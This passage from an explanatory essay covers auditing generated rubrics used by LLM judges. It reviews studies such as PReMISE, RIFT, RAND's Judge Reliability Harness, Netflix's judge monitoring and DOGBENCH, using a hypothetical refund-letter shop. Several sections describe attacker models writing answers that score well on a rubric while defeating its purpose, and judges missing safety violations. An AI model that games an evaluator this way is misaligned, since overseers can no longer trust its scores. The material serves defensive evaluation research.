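Disagreement is better evidence about accuracy than agreement is. If two judges give opposite yes/no verdicts and only one verdict can be right, one of the judges must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree. The refund judges disagreed on 40% of the letters at first, so their average error rate had to be at least 20%, and it was exactly 20%. After the clarification they never disagreed, and from their verdicts alone, their error rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

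A shop can therefore use low agreement to find unclear criteria and choose which letters a person should read. High agreement shows that judges can apply a criterion consistently, but people have to check whether it means what they intended and whether the rubric leaves out something important. A judge can miss fundamental errors even when it has the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. In a Polish study described in *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, such a judge gave three model-written exam answers 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points.

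Experts can be wrong about what helps the reader, so outcomes matter too. The shop could count how many customers write back to ask why it refused the refund. Some will write back because they are angry rather than confused, so the shop should randomly send customers with similar claims one of two versions of the letter and compare the replies.

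## How can generated criteria be audited?

A shop can audit generated criteria by reading them, testing how a judge uses them, recording who wrote and changed them, and letting outsiders object. These checks take less work than an experiment on customers, which a shop can't run for every criterion. Researchers developed most of these methods for rubrics that people wrote or that serve many cases, so a shop that generates a new rubric for every letter would have to adapt them.

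### Reading the text

The broadest audit comes from PReMISE, the Amazon study of reusable rubrics. Roy and colleagues check four things:

- Structure: three models vote on five yes/no questions about each criterion, such as whether it tests a single behaviour and whether its scope is clear.
- Reliability: several judges score the same answers, one judge scores them repeatedly, and the team paraphrases each criterion to see whether the scores hold.
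- Preference fit: the team measures how often the criteria apply to real requests, and how well a judge using them predicts which answers people preferred.
- Robustness: an attacker model writes 500 answers per criterion, each meant to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. The "fool rate" is the share of these answers that get at least 7 out of 10 from the judge and that another model confirms as exploits.

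None of the six audited rubric sources came first on every measure. Judges agreed about equally well on the criteria from AgentEval (alpha of 0.58) and Inverse CAI (0.56), but the fool rate was 33% for AgentEval and 52% for Inverse CAI. High agreement therefore doesn't mean that a rubric is hard to exploit.

Roy and colleagues also offer two repairs. The first drops criteria that often separate two answers but don't favour the one people preferred. This raised the judge's accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, which only brought PReMISE level with its best rival (68.7%). As a side effect, the share of criteria that applied to a typical request fell from 58% to 34% on one dataset.

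The second repair rewrites criteria that attackers can exploit. A model gets examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a small edit, such as a limit on when the criterion applies or a note on what not to reward. For the refund letter, it might add "do not reward a letter that only cites company policy" to "gives a reason". The system accepts the edit if the fool rate falls on separate test data and agreement between judges doesn't fall too far. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.519. When people checked the exploits that the verifying model had confirmed, they agreed in 72.7% of cases, so both fool rates are probably too high.

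For a rubric with 20 criteria, this audit needs 10,000 attacks. That may be reasonable for a company-wide rubric, but it is far too many for one that will grade a single letter. A company could instead audit the criteria that recur in its generated rubrics.

RIFT is a less demanding approach. It lists common rubric faults for a reviewer or a model to look for. According to *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), three experts first wrote free-form critiques of real rubrics, and GPT-5.2 grouped these into candidate faults. Experts then labelled more rubrics and revised the list until new rubrics revealed no new faults. That paper lists nine faults, Chen and colleagues' survey describes a version with eight, and *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, defines seven. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

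| Fault | Meaning | Example in a refund rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Relies on a matter of taste without saying what counts | "Sounds professional" |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements | "Apologises and gives a reason" |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a fact check without supplying the fact | "States the correct deadline" |
| Missing criteria | Omits something the request implies | Nothing about whether promised credit exists |
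| Hackable | Rewards something easy to inflate | A point for each policy clause the letter quotes |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad work similar scores | Only criteria that nearly every letter meets |
| Redundant | Counts the same thing twice | "Apologises" and "expresses regret" |

According to Chen and colleagues, automatic detection of these faults reaches an F1 score of up to 0.86. At that score, if the detector's two kinds of error were equally common, it would miss 14% of the real faults, and 14% of its warnings would be false. I expect some faults to be much harder to detect than others. A model can spot the fault in "sounds professional" by reading the criterion, but to notice a missing criterion, it has to know what the request calls for. The generator has already overlooked that requirement, and a detector built on the same model may well overlook it too.

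People can also audit the text. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark for AI agents, had two doctoral students in computer science review the human-curated rubrics for 180 of its 300 tasks. For each task, the students answered three questions:

1. Does the rubric measure the ability that the task is meant to test? (Yes for 94.4% of tasks.)
2. Does it cover the main conditions for success? (96.1%)
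3. Can the grader check its criteria with the evidence available? (97.2%)

These questions are also useful for auditing generated rubrics, especially the third. The high percentages may be partly due to the method, however. The students read each finished rubric before judging its coverage, and a plausible list makes it harder to think of what is missing. Some of the benchmark's tasks also concern clinical pharmacy, labour law or earthquake-resistant design, where a computer scientist could easily miss an important omission.

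### Testing how a judge uses the criteria

A well-written criterion is little use if the judge misapplies it. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, free software from the RAND Corporation, alters graded answers and checks whether a judge responds correctly. It can change an answer's layout, wording or length without changing its meaning, rewrite it to break the rubric, or resubmit it unchanged.

RAND tried the harness on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. The judges did worst when marking school essays from 1 to 6. On average, they passed 60% of the checks after a paraphrase and between 35% and 52.5% after three kinds of layout change. RAND concludes that layout affects judges more than paraphrasing does. However, the average was only 37.5% when the harness resubmitted essays unchanged, so the low layout scores may have little to do with layout. On a benchmark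 of dangerous requests, paraphrasing reduced reliability more than layout changes did. Most tests used only ten items per benchmark, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the harness than as a ranking of judges.

By the paper's figures, the harness's tests cost about two dollars or less per judge on each benchmark. The human work can be more expensive, since reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that a model had edited to contain a violation. To test criteria instead of answers, a shop would keep the letters fixed and edit the rubric, as Weng and colleagues did with safety policies.

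For some criteria, the best solution is to replace the judge with a program. Ye and colleagues gave a judge model the full transcript of each agent's work and the grading code, and it still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that fixed rules had caught. Human reviewers, who didn't know which system had flagged what, confirmed all 12. A shop could use a program to check whether a letter gives the 30-day deadline.

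One-off tests can't detect later changes, so judges in regular use need monitoring. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a system at Netflix. Its judges check short messages that explain why a member might like a film or series. Writing experts supplied the original criteria, and a model revised them in light of the judges' mistakes. The monitoring has four steps:

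1. Each week, the system samples about 300 messages, including some that the judges rejected, and takes more of them from newly added titles.
2. At least three people grade each message, and the majority verdict becomes the reference.
3. The team compares the judge and each person with that reference, for example on the share of bad messages they catch. An alert goes off if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average person.
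4. After an alert, a model revises the rubric. A person reviews the new version before it goes live, and the old one stays available in case the team needs to go back to it.

The judge never triggered an alert during a five-week trial with tens of millions of members. That is reassuring about the judge, but it leaves the fourth step untested in live use. Offline tests still give a good reason to keep the review and the old rubric. On one of the three criteria, revising the rubric from pass/fail labels alone made the judge worse at catching bad messages in every round. Adding the reasons people gave for their verdicts made it better.

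The alert threshold drops when the human graders disagree more, so that a judge doesn't fail just because the week's messages were hard for everyone. But one careless grader can also lower it. If three people catch 90%, 88% and 86% of the bad messages, the judge has to catch at least 84%. If they catch 95%, 90% and 70%, it only has to catch about 59%.

The judge and the people also follow the same guidelines, so they can agree perfectly on a bad standard. When Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, the standard changes for both, so the agreement figures can't show whether the revision helped. Reviewers found such problems by reading the messages, some of which met every required criterion but were still confusing.

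### Keeping a record

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for anyone who uses a model as a judge. It has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, early trials, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Developers answer questions about how they selected and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, and whose values they embed. They also state whether the criteria changed after the judge was tuned and which model version they used.

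The questions come from a review of earlier research, which doesn't show whether answering them leads to better criteria. The question about values may be the hardest to answer well, because you can't tell where a criterion came from by reading it. The shop can at least state what it knows, such as who wrote the generator's instructions and whose labels it used.

Filling in the cards once for the whole system would be more practical than answering 45 questions for each of several thousand rubrics. A program could log each rubric with its request, prompt, weights, date and model version. The log should also record who edits a criterion and why. A hash like the one in RULERS would reveal any unlogged edit.

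These records make other audits possible, because a shop that kept last year's rubrics can apply them to this year's letters. They don't show whether a judge has started to read the same words differently. They can also list the wrong model version if a provider changes a model without announcing it.

### Letting others object

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on updating the documentation of open-source software. It combines an audit by a second model with a check against the software's maintainers. One model researches the change and drafts a rubric, then a model from a different family challenges it. If the two disagree about a criterion, they must cite evidence, such as a line of code or a maintainer's comment, and they withdraw any criterion that lacks it. The debate ends when the auditor accepts the rubric or a set limit is reached.

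One debate concerned a software update that let users enter several file names at once. The draft rubric also expected the documentation to explain that web addresses would work. The rubric's author argued that most of the sample answers had mentioned this. The auditor replied that the original request and the tests concerned only local files, and the author agreed to give the criterion a lower priority. This kind of objection is useful because readers don't necessarily need a detail that many models include.

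To check the finished rubrics, maintainers commented on sample answers for 23 tasks without seeing the generated criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned their comments into draft criteria, which the maintainers edited and approved. The generated rubrics covered 220 of the resulting 242 criteria (91%), missed 17 and contradicted 5. Liu and colleagues also graded the same answers with the generated rubrics and with the maintainers' criteria, and the two sets of scores put 85% of the answer pairs for each task in the same order.

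This is much better coverage than in RubricBench, where no method recovered more than 54% of the human criteria. The research step probably helped, since the model could install the software and try it. But the test was also easier because the generator and the maintainers both worked from sample answers, so both lists were likely to include the faults visible in those answers. Liu and colleagues report results only for finished rubrics, so we don't know how much the debate contributed.

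The maintainers took 30 to 60 minutes to write each rubric, so covering all 205 tasks that needed new documentation would have taken about 100 to 200 hours. Their tastes also differed. One preferred pages that explain everything in one place, while another preferred to reveal details gradually. With one maintainer per project, readers can't tell from a rubric which requirements are widely shared. The maintainers weren't always right, either. The generated criteria caught errors in documentation that projects had already accepted, including a command that failed because of a stray slash.

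This check relied on maintainers, who are experts, and gave the documentation's readers no say. Shan and Shao want the public to help write criteria before a standard takes effect. A good test would have one group of customers propose criteria for refund letters and a second group vote on them. The shop would then check whether the chosen criteria predict a third group's reactions better than the generated ones do. It should report disagreements between groups of customers as well as the average, because a majority may not care about a requirement that matters a great deal to people who read the letter in a second language.

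### What each audit costs and misses

| Audit | Main cost | Changes it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| PReMISE | 500 attacks per criterion, plus human preference data | Anything that happens after the audit |
| RIFT | A model or person reads each rubric | Version shift and semantic drift, since the text stays the same |
| *Claw-Eval*'s human audit | Two reviewers for each of 180 tasks | Anything after the audit |
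| *Judge Reliability Harness* | About two dollars or less per judge and benchmark, plus human checks | Changes in the criteria |
| Netflix's monitoring | At least 900 human verdicts a week | Drift that the judge and the human graders share |
| *LLJ Cards* | 45 answers for each evaluation | Changes that nobody notices or records |
| *DOGBENCH*'s check | 30 to 60 minutes per maintainer rubric | Later changes in the generator, the judge or the readers' needs |

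Repeating an audit would catch some of the later changes. The shop would still need to know how much its criteria vary when nothing has changed, and none of these audits measures that.

### A test with 3,000 rubrics

The shop can measure this variation itself. Suppose it takes 100 complaints and tests two versions of the generator with three wordings of the instructions. For every complaint, each version writes five rubrics under each wording, which makes 30 rubrics per complaint and 3,000 in total. One fixed judge then applies each complaint's 30 rubrics to the same four letters.

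Even at the 25 cents per rubric that Gerek and colleagues paid for programming tasks, 3,000 rubrics would cost $750. If each rubric had ten criteria, the judge would have to give 120,000 verdicts, so the grading may well cost more than the rubrics.

The 30 rubrics for one complaint form 435 pairs:

| What differs between the two rubrics | Pairs per complaint | What can make their scores differ |
|---|---|---|
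| Only the sample | 60 | Sampling noise |
| The wording of the instructions | 150 | Sampling noise and wording |
| The generator version | 75 | Sampling noise and version |
| Both wording and version | 150 | All of these |

For each kind of pair, the shop takes the difference between the two scores for the same letter, squares it, and averages the squares. Squares are convenient because the separate effects add up:

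average squared difference = 2σ² + g²

σ is the standard deviation of the scores from repeated samples, and g is the typical gap that the change in wording or version causes. For pairs that differ only in the sample, g is zero, so subtracting their average from the average for the other pairs leaves g². These figures are hypothetical, but the noise is close to what Gerek and colleagues measured.

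| Pairs | Average squared difference | After subtracting noise | Typical gap (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample differs | 0.0128 | – | – |
| Wording differs | 0.0146 | 0.0018 | 0.04 |
| Version differs | 0.0228 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |

In this example, a new generator version changes a letter's score by about 0.10, and a new wording changes it by about 0.04. If the shop didn't subtract the noise, the typical differences would be 0.15 and 0.12, and the wording would seem to matter almost as much as the version. The noise includes the judge's inconsistency, which the shop can measure by grading some letters twice with the same rubric.

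A gap of 0.10 doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. The new version might raise half of the scores and lower the other half, which would leave the average unchanged but still change which letters win. The shop should also compute the average change with its sign and count how often the best letter changes, separately for each wording of the instructions, because an upgrade can make rubrics stricter under one wording and more lenient under another.

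To find out why scores changed, the shop can recalculate them with equal weights. If the gap between versions nearly disappears, the new version mostly changed the weights. Otherwise, the shop can count how often each requirement appears in the rubrics. If the 30-day deadline appears in 13 of the old version's 15 rubrics but only 4 of the new version's 15, the upgrade has probably changed the standard.

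The 43,500 pairs come from only 100 complaints, and each rubric appears in many pairs, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The shop should resample whole complaints to estimate the uncertainty. The results apply only to these three wordings and this particular upgrade. The comparison holds the judge fixed, so it can't detect changes in the judge, and the shop still needs an anchor set for that.

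### Where people still have to read

Before the test starts, someone has to confirm that the three sets of instructions ask for the same thing. Otherwise, what looks like a wording effect may be a sensible response to a different request. If a model matches criteria across rubrics, people should also check a sample of its matches.

The test can show that the new rubrics no longer include the deadline, but a person has to decide whether that matters. It also can't reveal a requirement that all 30 rubrics omit, so the shop needs criteria from people who haven't seen the generated ones. Two employees could each write rubrics for the same 20 complaints: the ten where the generator versions differ most, and ten chosen at random. At the pace of the *DOGBENCH* maintainers, this would take 20 to 40 hours in total. Comparing the two employees' rubrics would also show how much people's criteria differ.

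The random complaints matter because an omission shared by all the rubrics causes no gap between versions. But ten may be too few, because if the generator omits something important for one complaint in ten, a random set of ten has a 35% chance of including none of the affected complaints. The shop would need 29 to bring that chance below 5%, and even then it would find the omission only if one of the employees thought of the missing requirement.
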